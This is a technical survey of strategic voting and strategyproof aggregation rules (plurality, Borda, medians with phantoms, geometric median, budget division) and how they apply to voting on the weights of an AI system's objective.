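Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, use the contrast between the last two columns, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Chamberlain and Rothschild. With a million other voters, someone certain that p is 0.51 expects A to win by about 20,000 votes, give or take a thousand or two, so a tie is practically impossible. Someone unsure of p considers every possible margin from a 20,000-vote loss to a 60,000-vote win about equally likely. The margin must be even, so there are about 40,000 possibilities, and the chance of a tie is about 1 in 40,000. Few voters could know p to within a percentage point, so the last column, where the chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/N, is more realistic.

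The expected gain from the lie is this chance multiplied by the difference in the voter's utility between A and B. With about 1,000 voters, as in OpenAI's survey, the gain can be as high as 0.025, so voters' ignorance offers little protection against lying. It offers much more with a million voters.

### What the voter is assumed to believe

Bayesian incentive compatibility is the usual definition of truthfulness that takes voters' beliefs into account. It requires that honesty maximise a voter's expected utility when the other voters are honest and everyone knows the distribution from which preferences are drawn. Plurality meets this requirement if every ranking is equally likely under that distribution. A vote then raises the chosen option's chance of winning by the same amount whichever option it is, and lowers every other option's chance equally, so voters do best to vote for their favourite.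 According to Leung and colleagues, Majumdar and Sen proved in 2004 that a large class of rules is strategyproof under this belief.

The guarantee can fail when voters' beliefs change. If a supporter of C thinks that each other voter is equally likely to vote for A or B, and that none will vote for C, then under plurality she does better by voting for whichever of A and B she prefers than by voting truthfully for C. A designer who relies on Bayesian incentive compatibility therefore has to know what voters believe.

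Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard that covers many possible beliefs about other voters' reports. Each voter believes that the other reports are independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible preference some chance. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε above 0, no voter can expect to gain more than ε by lying once the electorate is large enough. The size required may depend on the distribution.

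| Standard | Honesty must be best against | Gain from lying that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-strategyproofness | Every possible set of other ballots | Up to ε |
| Strategyproofness in the large | Every distribution that gives all preferences some chance | An amount that shrinks to zero as the electorate grows |
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | One distribution that everyone knows | None |

Azevedo and Budish designed their standard for markets, where it separates good mechanisms from bad ones fairly well. Suppose a government sells two bonds per bidder, and all buyers pay the same market-clearing price. If every other bidder asks for two bonds at $100, the last bidder can push the price down to zero by asking for only one. This auction therefore isn't ε-strategyproof for any small ε, however many bidders there are. But a bidder who doesn't know the other bids can't expect to have this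 effect on the price, so the auction is strategyproof in the large. If winners instead pay whatever they bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the bonds are worth to them, even when they can't affect the price. Studies that Azevedo and Budish cite found considerable underbidding when winners paid their own bids and hardly any when all buyers paid the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders.

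The standard is almost useless for comparing voting rules, because every rule that treats voters alike satisfies it. Azevedo and Budish divide the gain from imitating another participant into the gain from receiving what that participant receives and the gain from changing the overall distribution of reports. In a vote everyone receives the same result, so the first gain is zero. The second shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n as the number of voters, n, grows.

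A rule that elects the option ranked first by the fewest voters is strategyproof in the large, because it treats voters alike. But no voter has any reason to be honest under this rule. Ranking their least favourite option first instead of their favourite can only help, because it makes the favourite more likely to win and the least favourite less likely.

Azevedo and Budish conclude that the standard isn't useful for voting. They also define a strict version, which requires honesty to remain noticeably better than at least one other report, for at least one distribution, however large the electorate becomes. No rule that gives everyone the same result can meet this strict version, because in the limit no single report affects the result.

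### Comparing a tiny gain with the cost of lying

As the electorate grows, honest and false ballots both lose influence, but a false one may still serve the voter better. In the first example, a supporter of C does better by voting for A whether there are a thousand voters or a million. Marking A is as easy as marking C, so unless the voter values honesty for its own sake, even a minute chance of helping A is a reason to lie.

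Large electorates therefore encourage honesty only when lying is itself a burden to the voter. Azevedo and Budish show that if working out or submitting a lie lowers a voter's utility by any fixed amount, honesty is the best choice in a large enough electorate.

The electorate may have to be very large. If lying lowers a voter's utility by c, then in an even race the expected gain from lying stays below c only when N is more than 2/(πc²). For c = 0.01 that is about 6,400 voters. In the earlier example, where a lie cost $5 and the largest stake was $50,000, c was 0.0001, which requires about 64 million voters. A voter who thinks p could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53 expects to gain less from lying, so 250,000 voters are enough.

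Some lies also require much less information than others. A voter can vote tactically under plurality knowing only that their favourite has no chance and which of the leading options they prefer. Most people can learn from the news which options have a chance.

The argument is even weaker for voters who care about other people. Suppose a voter thinks A would be better than B by 0.01 for each of N other people, and believes p lies between 0.49 and 0.53. A false vote for A succeeds with probability 25/N, and success brings a total benefit of 0.01N, so the vote's expected benefit to others is 0.25 however large N is. Objectives that govern a widely used system may well attract voters who think this way.

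### Carroll's worst-case rates

Every ordinary voting rule is strategyproof in the large, so a designer needs to know how quickly the gain from lying shrinks under each one as the electorate grows. *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents* (Carroll 2012) measures this gain by a rule's susceptibility, defined as the largest expected utility that any voter can gain by misreporting. For voting rules, the maximum is taken over every ranking the voter might hold, every lie, and every belief under which the other ballots are independent draws from one distribution. Susceptibility is therefore an ε for voters who know the probabilities of the other ballots but not the ballots themselves.

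The online appendices to Carroll (2013), *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, contain these rates for N other voters and m options:

| Rule | Susceptibility when N is large | N = 10,000, m = 3 | N = 10,000, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Between ½√(m/(πN)) and √(m/(πN)) | 0.008 | 0.009 to 0.018 |
| Borda count | At least k√(2/(πN)), where k is (m − 2)/2 rounded up | At least 0.008 | At least 0.032 |
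| Black's rule | Same lower bound as the Borda count, for m ≥ 5 | Not covered | At least 0.032 |

Black's rule elects the option that beats every other head to head, and uses the Borda count if no option does. With three options, the susceptibility of plurality is exactly the chance of being decisive in an even race. With more options, the susceptibility can be higher because the leaders may have fewer votes each. If ten options are almost level, the top two together have only about a fifth of the ballots, and a tie between two small totals is more likely than one between two large totals.

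The Borda count does worse because one lie can overcome several margins. With ten options, suppose half the other voters are expected to rank A first and B second, and half to rank B first and A second, with the remaining options in the same order below. A voter who prefers A to B and both to the rest gives A one more point than B by voting honestly, but nine more by moving B to the bottom. If the number of other voters is even and ties go to A, the lie changes the winner when A is behind by 2, 4, 6 or 8 points on the other ballots. Each of these margins is about as likely as a tie, so the chance that the lie changes the winner is about four times the chance of a tie. Under plurality, the same voter would gain nothing by lying, because an honest ballot already counts fully for A.

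This reverses the ranking by manipulation leverage, which favoured the Borda count because even an honest vote has a large influence under it. Carroll also found that several rules previously thought to resist manipulation are more susceptible to it than plurality is.

Carroll justifies using a single number by modeling a designer who knows the smallest loss that any lie causes a voter. If a rule's susceptibility is no higher than this loss, everybody votes honestly. If it is higher, some combination of preferences and beliefs makes all voters submit the ballots that lead to the designer's worst result. The threshold is sharp because this designer prepares for the worst case. A designer who knew more about voters' beliefs could reasonably accept a susceptibility somewhat above the loss from lying.

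### Why exact honesty under every belief is impossible

McLennan proved in 2011 that, even when voters don't know one another's ballots, only random dictatorship reduces the gain from dishonesty to zero under every belief in which the other voters' preferences are independent draws from one distribution. According to Leung and colleagues, the theorem applies to rules for three or more options that treat voters alike and never elect an option when everyone prefers another.

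Surprisingly, uncertainty does not relax strategyproofness much, because swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot must leave every other option's expected chance of winning unchanged, as in Gibbard's proof about strategyproof lotteries.

For a given rule and electorate, the expected change in a third option's chance is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the voter's belief, with one term for each possible count of the other ballots. If the polynomial is zero for every belief, all its coefficients are zero. Requiring zero expected change for every belief is therefore equivalent to requiring that the swap have no effect on the third option at any set of ballots, which is the property Gibbard's proof depends on.

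Leung and colleagues' own impossibility theorem, described earlier, extends this to rules that fail with a small probability. They note that adding error terms to McLennan's proof would show only that the rule is within about n times that probability of random dictatorship, so a rule that fails one time in n could still be far from random dictatorship. Their stronger proof removes the factor of n and excludes this possibility.

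Allowing a small gain from lying doesn't help if the gain has to shrink too quickly as the electorate grows. Leung and colleagues report a result of Carroll's that extends a version of McLennan's theorem to deterministic rules whose gain from lying falls faster than n^(−3/2). With 10,000 voters, n^(−3/2) is one in a million. Plurality's susceptibility for three options is about 0.008, which is far higher, so the theorem leaves considerable room for better rules.

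### Voters who think in round numbers

Leung and colleagues look for such rules by restricting what voters can believe. They call a belief α-coarse if its probabilities lie on an evenly spaced grid whose steps are at least α. With α = 0.01, a voter may think that 50% or 51% of people favour A, but not 50.25%. The restriction draws on behavioural economics research suggesting that people think in categories and round probabilities.

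Ordinary plurality still rewards lying under coarse beliefs. A voter who prefers C and expects the others to divide evenly between A and B holds a very coarse belief, yet can gain an amount of order 1/√n by voting for A. Leung and colleagues therefore propose a rule called Repeated Plurality Elimination:

1. Count first places. If one option leads all the others by more than a set margin, which grows roughly with √n, elect it.
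2. Otherwise, keep the options within that margin of the leader and eliminate the rest.
3. Count again, using each ballot's highest remaining option, and repeat.
4. If nobody has a clear lead and no more options can be eliminated, elect the one with the most votes.

Under this rule the supporter of C can vote honestly, because the rule eliminates C and then counts the ballot for A against B.

Suppose there are a million voters, α is 0.01 and the margin is 5,000 votes. A voter with a coarse belief expects the gap between two options to be either zero or at least 10,000 votes. The actual gap is usually within one or two thousand votes of the expected one. If the expected gap is zero, the voter's chance of deciding whether an option survives is only a few in a billion. By the last count, all the remaining options have the same expected support, so the voter has no reason to lie under plurality.

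More generally, the possible gain falls exponentially with the number of voters, once the electorate is large enough for the chosen grid. The same is true of a variant that repeatedly eliminates every option close to last place, in the style of instant runoff. In both methods, as in ordinary instant runoff, moving an option up a ballot can make it less likely to win, because the change may affect which rivals survive.

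To remove any remaining incentive to lie, Leung and colleagues occasionally replace the result with that of a lottery under which lying is strictly harmful. The possible gain from lying is so small that even an extremely rare lottery outweighs it, provided voters' utilities are also coarse. With more than 10,000 voters, the probability that the designer would choose an option everyone likes less than some other option is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

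Núñez and Pivato have a more general aim in *Truth-Revealing Voting Rules for Large Populations* (2019). For any deterministic voting rule, they construct a randomized rule that almost always produces the same result and gives voters a reason to be honest if the population is large enough. In a simple version, which follows one randomly chosen voter with probability q, a liar loses at most q/n in expectation. That is enough to deter lying when the voter is practically certain that the main vote won't be close, but not when the voter thinks p is between 0.49 and 0.53, because the chance of being decisive is then about 25/n and q can't exceed 1.

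The coarse-belief result and McLennan's theorem both assume that the other preferences are independent draws from one distribution, but McLennan's theorem allows every such distribution. One such distribution puts A's support at 50.25% and B's at 49.75%, which makes the expected gap exactly the 5,000-vote margin. The voter then has about a 0.08% chance of deciding whether B survives. The coarse-belief result excludes this belief, and it requires the electorate to be large compared with the fineness of the grid.

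How reasonable this is depends on how voters form their beliefs. The guarantee also covers a voter who is unsure which of several coarse beliefs is right. But someone who thinks A's support could be any number between 49% and 53%, without rounding, has about a 0.0025% chance of deciding whether B survives, the same as the chance of a tie under plurality. The exponentially small bound no longer applies to that voter. The new rule still has an advantage over plurality, because supporters of a hopeless option can vote honestly in the first count.

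### Polls, running totals and AI advisers

The guarantees in this section become weaker as voters learn about one another. A poll narrows a voter's estimate of p and shows which options are hopeless. Suppose a voter is one of a million and one, and initially considers every value of p equally likely. Their chance of being decisive between A and B is one in a million. An exact tie in a poll of 1,000 people raises that chance to 25 in a million, and an exact tie in a poll of 10,000 raises it to 80 in a million. A 55–45 split in a poll of 1,000 instead lowers it from one in a million to about one in six million. Polls therefore make lying more attractive mainly when the vote is close.

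Better polls also undermine the assumption of coarse beliefs. Leung and colleagues note that when beliefs come from observed frequencies, the spacing of the grid is inversely proportional to the number of observations. A poll of 10,000 people gives steps of 0.0001, or 100 votes in an electorate of a million. The result normally varies by far more than that, so no margin can separate options with equal expected support from those with slightly different support.

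Polls can also mislead voters. Li's *Essays in bounded rationality and economic experiments* reports an experiment in which only some voters knew the candidates' quality and the others learned about it from polls. When the polls systematically favoured one candidate, that candidate won more often because voters didn't correct for the bias. The experiment concerned judgements of quality rather than lying about preferences, but it suggests that whoever controls the polls could also influence which options tactical voters abandon.

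Running totals are more informative than polls. In an even race with a million ballots, a voter's chance of being decisive is 0.08%, but it rises to 0.8% if A and B are level with 10,000 ballots still to come. The last voter knows the exact effect of every possible ballot, which is the situation the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes. Voters who can revise their ballots after seeing others' are in that situation repeatedly. Tsang, Salehi-Abari and Larson (2018), in *Boundedly Rational Voters in Large(r) Networks*, simulate voters who see only their friends' ballots. Simple rules of thumb reduced the computation needed for strategic voting by several orders of magnitude, and the voters' behaviour remained broadly similar.

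An AI adviser could read the polls, learn the voting rule and recommend a ballot in seconds. This would remove most of the effort of voting strategically, which is what makes honesty worthwhile in a large electorate. A widely used adviser might also know how many of its users plan to vote, which no individual voter knows. The greater danger is that it could give thousands of like-minded people the same advice, making them a coalition even if they never meet.

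A group of voters acting together becomes powerful when its size reaches roughly √n, where n is the number of voters. Xia proved that, for most common voting rules, when votes are independent draws from one distribution, the number of ballots someone must change to get a desired result is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. In an even race between A and B with a million other voters, a single supporter of C who switches to A has a 0.08% chance of changing the winner from B to A. If 1,000 supporters of C switch together, the chance is 34%.

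A designer can keep running totals secret until voting closes. But when a scheme updates its objective regularly, the results of earlier rounds are much harder to hide, because people can infer what won last time from how the system behaves.

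## Voting on the weights of an objective

A designer can ask voters for numbers instead of a ranking, such as how much weight an objective should give each of several goals. In organ allocation, for example, policy designers draw on the preferences of transplant surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators to decide which attributes should count and how heavily, according to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026). These groups often want different things, and they can misreport both which attributes matter and how much.

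Voting on numbers can avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because numbers have a natural order. A voter who wants a weight of 0.3 will normally prefer 0.4 to 0.8, so some preferences don't occur. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard condition, which is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that each voter has one ideal point and, of two results on the same side of it, prefers the nearer.

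### One weight: the mean and the median

Suppose five voters have ideal weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.42 and the median is 0.3.

If the designer uses the mean, the voter at 0.6 can report 1 and raise the result from 0.42 to 0.5. Without an upper limit on the scale, this voter could report 1.5 and get exactly 0.6. The others have the same incentive to exaggerate. If the voters at 0.6 and 0.9 report 1 and the other three report 0, the mean is 0.4, and no voter can gain by changing their ballot. The ballots then show only whether each voter wants more or less than 0.4.

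The median is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can get a better result by misreporting. Let n be odd and let M be the median of the honest ballots. A voter whose ideal is M already has the best possible result. If a voter's ideal is above M, at least (n + 1)/2 other ballots are at or below M. This voter can't change those ballots, so the median can't rise above M. A report below M might lower the median, which this voter would like less. The same argument in reverse covers a voter whose ideal is below M.

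Coalitions can't gain either. Pushing the median above M would require at least one voter with an ideal at or below M to raise their ballot, and that voter would be worse off. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits Hervé Moulin with proving in 1980 that, for single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule also resists manipulation by groups.

With an even number of voters, the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle ballots again lets voters gain by misreporting. If two voters have ideals of 0.4 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.6, but the first voter can get 0.4 by reporting 0. Always taking the lower of the two middle ballots avoids this.

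### Moulin's family of rules

Moulin also found all the other rules that work. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, state the theorem for a scale from 0 to 1. A continuous rule that treats voters alike is strategyproof exactly when there are n + 1 fixed numbers α₀, …, αₙ such that

result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₀, …, αₙ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the ballots. The fixed numbers are known as phantoms, because they act like the ballots of extra voters who never change their minds.

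The phantoms come from a property that Jennings and colleagues use as their definition of strategyproofness. Lowering a ballot that is already below the result can't change the result, and neither can raising one that is already above it. So one can move every ballot below the result to 0 and every ballot above it to 1 without changing the result. If the result was not somebody's ballot, it must therefore equal what the rule chooses when k voters report 0 and the rest report 1, for some k. Since the rule treats voters alike, this value depends only on k. The phantoms are the n + 1 values given by k = 0 to n.

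For the five voters above, different phantoms give very different results:

| Positions of the six phantoms | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0 and three at 1 | Takes the ordinary median | 0.3 |
| Five at 0 and one at 1 | Takes the lowest ballot | 0.1 |
| All at 0.5 | Ignores the voters | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | Uses evenly spaced phantoms | 0.4 |

The rule is Pareto efficient exactly when there is at least one phantom at each end of the scale. One phantom at each end cancels the other, so only the remaining n − 1 can affect the outcome.

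A designer who wants a minority to have some effect can use evenly spaced phantoms. If 51% of voters want a weight of 0 and 49% want 1, the ordinary median is 0, but evenly spaced phantoms give 0.49. Freeman and colleagues show that the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is the only continuous strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and splits the scale in proportion in this way. Jennings and colleagues add that it has the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule if a voter's loss is the squared distance between the chosen weight and their ideal weight, and ideal weights are spread evenly over the scale.

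In the example, the rule gives 0.4, the same result that strategic voters produced under the mean. The two results match in general. When everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the mean settles where it equals the share of voters who want a higher result, and evenly spaced phantoms lead to the same point. A designer who likes the mean but expects voters to game it can therefore use this rule to get the result that strategic voting would produce, but from honest ballots.

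### Several weights

The obvious extension is to take the median of each weight separately. This is strategyproof if each voter wants the result as close as possible to their ideal in straight-line distance, because no lie can bring any weight closer to the voter's ideal.

Taking the median report for each weight can reward a dishonest vote when a voter cares about how the weights relate to each other. Suppose a voter's ideal is (0.5, 0.5), but they care most that the two weights be equal. The other two voters report (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9). If the first voter reports honestly, the result is (0.5, 0.9). If they instead report 0.9 for the first weight, the result is (0.9, 0.9), which they prefer. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Zhou that applies to other rules too. If voters may have any continuous preferences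 under which a blend of two results is never worse than both, a strategyproof rule that can vary the result in two or more dimensions must be a dictatorship.

If voters do care only about straight-line distance, a designer has few strategyproof alternatives to separate medians. Kim and Roush proved a version of this for two weights in 1984, and Jia's *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) extends it to any number. Jia considers strategyproof rules that treat voters alike, choose any ballot that all voters submit, shift the result when all ballots shift together, and limit how far one voter can move the result. Every such rule picks a ballot of fixed rank, such as the third lowest, along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes. The axes need not be the original weights, so a designer could, for example, take medians of the sum and the difference of two weights.

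Separate medians also do fairly well on welfare. Gravin and Jia proved earlier that the voters' total distance from the result is never more than √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the minimum. Jia shows that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for all numbers of voters and weights. With a fixed number of voters, treating one of them differently can lower the ratio slightly. For four voters and three or more weights, counting one voter's ballot twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. For a fixed number of weights, the largest such improvement shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

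With three or more weights, taking the median of each weight separately can produce a result that nobody would choose. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give the example of three voters with ideals (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each median is 0, so the objective gives no weight to anything. If all three voters agreed to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the result would be at a distance of 0.82 from each voter's ideal instead of 1. Separate medians therefore lose the protection against coalitions that the median has for a single weight.

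### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the ballots. In effect, each voter pulls the result towards their ballot with the same force, however far away the ballot is, and the result settles where the forces balance. In the three-voter example, that point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A minority of voters can't move the geometric median wherever they like, whereas a single voter can do this to the mean if ballots are unbounded.

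The geometric median isn't strategyproof, however, because a voter can gain by lying to change the direction in which their vote pulls the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple example in which a voter who lies divides the distance between the result and their ideal by nearly 1.15. They prove that this factor has no upper bound across all cases.

Their positive result concerns large electorates. Suppose there are at least five weights, and the other ballots are independent draws from a smooth distribution. Once there are enough voters, it is nearly certain that lying can divide a voter's distance from the result by little more than

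(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ).

Here, Λ compares how sharply the average distance to the ballots rises in different directions from the geometric median. It is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If opinions are equally spread in every direction, Λ is 1 and a voter gains nothing by lying. With Λ = 4 the factor is 1.25, and with Λ = 100 it is 5.05. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive the formula for two dimensions and give looser bounds for more, but Kantorovich's inequality shows that it is exact in any number of dimensions.

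Λ is large when voters disagree far more about one issue than about the rest. A liar then does best to shift their ballot towards the line along which the others are divided. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which such lies make reported opinions look even more polarised, which increases the reward for further lies. Voters might eventually ignore all but the most divisive issue.

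Despite these factors, a voter can gain little by lying in a large electorate of this kind. One ballot moves the geometric median by only about 1/n, so a voter can cut their distance from the result fivefold only if it was already extremely close to their ideal. The vicious circle matters more, since many small lies can add up.

A designer can reduce the incentive to vote untruthfully by rescaling the axes before computing the geometric median, which weakens each voter's influence on the most polarised issues. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the right rescaling would remove this incentive in the limit, but it is not known whether such a rescaling always exists or how to find it.

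### When the mean is safer

A designer may not need a median if one ballot can barely move the result. In *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) study voters whose utility can have almost any shape, as long as a small change in the result never changes it by much. They call a rule threshold strategyproof if no voter can gain more than a limited amount by lying once the electorate is large enough. They prove that a rule that treats voters alike has this property exactly when each voter's influence on the result shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

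With n voters and a scale from 0 to 1, one ballot can move the mean by at most 1/n. No rule that respects unanimity can have a lower limit. If all the voters switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, the result must move from 0 to 1 in n steps, so at least one step must be 1/n or longer. Peters and colleagues prove that, with five or more voters, the mean is the only rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimity and needs the fewest voters to meet a limit on how far one ballot can move the result.

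The median fails this test. Suppose 500 voters report 0.5 for the strictness of a safety rule and 500 report 1. The last voter is a company whose first choice is 0.3, but it prefers 1 to 0.5 because the strictest rule would drive out its rivals. The median is 0.5 if the company honestly reports 0.3, but rises to 1 if it reports 1. Adding voters would not reduce the company's gain from lying as long as the others were evenly split between 0.5 and 1.

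The median works for any number of voters but requires single-peaked preferences, while the mean works for almost any preferences but requires many voters. Under the mean, nearly every voter also has a small incentive to exaggerate. Exaggerating takes almost no effort, since a voter with single-peaked preferences only has to guess whether the mean will be above or below their ideal value.

### What optimisation does to the guarantees

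The median stops being strategyproof when voters care about the option that the weights select and not about the weights themselves.

Take the two options from the first example in this report, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0), and let three voters have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0.9). The designer takes the median of each weight:

| | Medians | Score of a | Score of b | Winner |
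|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (1, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.75 | a |
| Voter 1 reports (2, 0) | (2, 0.9) | 1.45 | 1.5 | b |

Voters 1 and 2 gain and lose as much as in the first example. Voter 3 gains slightly, from 1.45 to 1.5, and welfare falls from 2.45 to 2.25. The lie moved the first median from 1, voter 1's true weight, to 2. A voter who cared about the weights themselves would never do this, but only the ratio between the weights affects the outcome, because b beats a whenever the second weight is less than half the first. Voter 1 couldn't lower the second median, so they raised the first.

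With two features and no negative weights, the designer can solve this by asking for the ratio directly. Each voter reports what share of the total weight the first feature should have, and the designer uses the median share. As the share moves away from a voter's own, the winning option never gets better for that voter. Let w₀ be the voter's true weights, and let w₁ lie between w₀ and some more distant weights w₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be the options that win under w₁ and w₂, and suppose the voter preferred x₂ to x₁. Then x₂ would score higher than x₁ under w₀ and at least as high under w₂. Since w₁ is a mixture of w₀ and w₂, x₂ would also score higher under w₁, so x₁ could not have won there. Preferences over the share are therefore single-peaked, apart from ties, and the median is strategyproof even for voters who care only about the outcome. In the example, the shares are 1, 0 and 0.69, so the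 median is 0.69 and b wins without anyone lying.

No such remedy exists in general for three features. Suppose there are three options, each with a different one of the features and neither of the others. A voter's weights can then put the options in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies however the designer combines the weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this impossibility by assuming that the system can set each feature to any level within a fixed range, whatever the levels of the others. Their median-based algorithm for RLHF, discussed in the next section, depends on this assumption. The best behaviour then maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so the procedure amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and voters do best by voting honestly. But the assumption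 rules out trade-offs, which are the main reason to ask for weights. In the three-voter example, the only way to get more of the first feature is to give up the second.

### Jumps at ties

The mean's guarantee also fails when the best-scoring option is chosen, because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the outcome. Suppose 1,000 voters report weights between 0 and 1, and the honest averages are 0.8 and 0.4002. Option a then scores 0.6001 and b scores 0.6. A voter with true weights (1, 0.3) values b at 0.75 and a at 0.65. By reporting (1, 0), this voter lowers the second average by 0.0003, which makes b win and reduces the second feature from 1/2 to 0 for everyone. Threshold strategyproofness doesn't apply, because it depends on small changes in the result having small effects on utility. The remaining protection against such misreporting is that a voter seldom knows the scores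 are so close.

A designer can limit the jump by smoothing the choice with the exponential mechanism, which here picks each option with probability proportional to e^(score/T). A higher temperature T makes the choice more random. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a study of rewards for language models, proves that this method always has a unique solution, which changes smoothly with the reward.

Smoothing helps with medians only at a high price, since one voter can still move a median a long way. In the three-voter example:

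| Temperature T | Chance of b if all are honest | Chance of b if voter 1 lies | Voter 1's gain | Score lost when all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 62% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At the highest temperature, the lie gains little because the votes hardly matter.

Smoothing works much better with the mean of many ballots. With 1,000 voters and weights between 0 and 1, one voter can change the gap between the scores of a and b by at most 0.00075. At a temperature of T = 0.01, this changes b's chance of winning by at most 0.00075/(4T), or about 2%, so no voter can gain more than about 0.01. The expected loss of score is at most 0.28T, or about 0.003. This loss grows with the number of options, but it is at most T times the natural logarithm of that number, which is 0.14 for a million options. The designer has to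 limit the size of the weights, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

The exponential formula isn't always best. Epasto (2020) finds in *Optimal Approximation* that this formula gives the best trade-off between smoothness and average loss under one measure of smoothness. A piecewise linear formula is better for a designer who wants to limit the worst-case loss, and it gives clearly inferior options no chance.

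### Dividing a fixed total

Sometimes the weights are themselves the outcome, as when voters decide how to divide a budget, a day's programme or a system's computing time. No later optimisation can then undo the guarantees. But the shares must add up to 1, and taking the median vote for each share separately usually gives a different total.

Freeman and colleagues solve this with moving phantoms. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise, at speeds the designer has fixed in advance, until the medians for the projects add up to 1. In their example, three voters propose (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The four phantoms stop at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where the medians are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

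These rules are strategyproof if a voter's loss is the sum of the differences between the result and their ideal share for each project. Suppose a voter lies and the phantoms stay where they were. Each median that changes must move away from the voter's ideal, as with a single weight. If these changes add up to Y, the sum of the shares differs from 1 by at most Y. Moving the phantoms to correct this can therefore bring the result back towards the voter's ideal by at most Y, so the voter never gains by lying.

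The phantoms' speeds determine how the rule treats minorities. Moving the phantoms one after another maximises welfare, but if 100 voters want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, the second project gets nothing. The independent markets rule moves the phantoms together, evenly spaced, and splits the money 100 to 99. Brandt and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can both split the money this way and always be Pareto efficient. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategyproof rules that don't use moving phantoms, but showed that the known limits on fairness apply to them too.

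In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) calculate how much welfare can be lost by requiring a voting rule to be proportional. They measure a voter's utility by how much of the budget goes where the voter wanted it. With m projects, the highest possible welfare can be (√m + 1)/2 times what any proportional rule achieves, which is 1.5 times for four projects and twice for nine. Their new moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, never exceeds this ratio, and no other proportional moving-phantom rule has higher welfare on any set of ballots.

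These results depend on how voters judge a division. Brandt and colleagues point out that, if only the sum of the differences matters, a voter whose ideal is (10%, 40%, 50%) should be fairly happy with (0%, 45%, 55%), although the first project gets nothing. They propose measuring utility by the project that does worst relative to the voter's ideal. Under this measure, voters can manipulate independent markets, but the Nash product rule, which chooses the division that maximises the product of all voters' utilities, is strategyproof even against groups of voters.

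The Nash product rule is also manipulable in another common setting, where each voter approves some projects and wants as much money as possible to go to them. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a}, {b, c} and {c}. The rule gives half the budget to a and half to c, so the first voter's utility is 1/2. If this voter instead claims to approve only b, the rule gives 1/4 to a and 3/8 each to b and c, and the voter's true utility rises to 5/8. The lie works because a still gets some money from the second voter's approval.

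Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that no such lie can more than double a voter's utility, so the rule's incentive ratio is 2. Let p be the honest division and q the division after the lie. Because p maximises the product of utilities, moving slightly from p towards q can't increase that product. This implies that if we divide each voter's true utility under q by their utility under p, the resulting ratios add up to at most n.

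The other n − 1 voters account for most of that total. A similar comparison shows that one voter's presence reduces the product of the others' utilities by less than a factor of e, whatever that voter reports. Switching from p to q therefore multiplies the others' product by more than 1/e. Their ratios must then average more than e^(−1/(n−1)), which exceeds 1 − 1/(n − 1). Those ratios therefore add up to more than n − 2, so the liar's ratio is less than 2.

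The proof works whenever utilities are concave, meaning that a blend of two divisions is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. It also extends to coalitions, whose members can't all more than double their utility. Aziz and colleagues show that a factor of 2 is the best possible for any rule with the Nash product's strongest fairness property. This property guarantees any group that approves a common project an average utility at least equal to the group's share of the electorate. By contrast, an earlier theorem by Brandl and colleagues shows that no exactly strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule can guarantee even that every voter has some money going to a project they approve.

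A ratio of 2 could still strongly tempt voters to lie, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated votes with 100 voters and ten projects, using three models of how approvals arise. Under the Nash product rule, some voter could gain by lying in practically every simulated vote, but the largest gain available to any voter averaged only 11% to 18% and was typically no more than about 50%. Under the maximum payment rule, one simulated voter could multiply their utility by 37. The Nash product rule's main weakness is therefore how often small lies benefit the voter. These lies can be easy to find, since a voter often only has to leave out a popular project that others will fund anyway.

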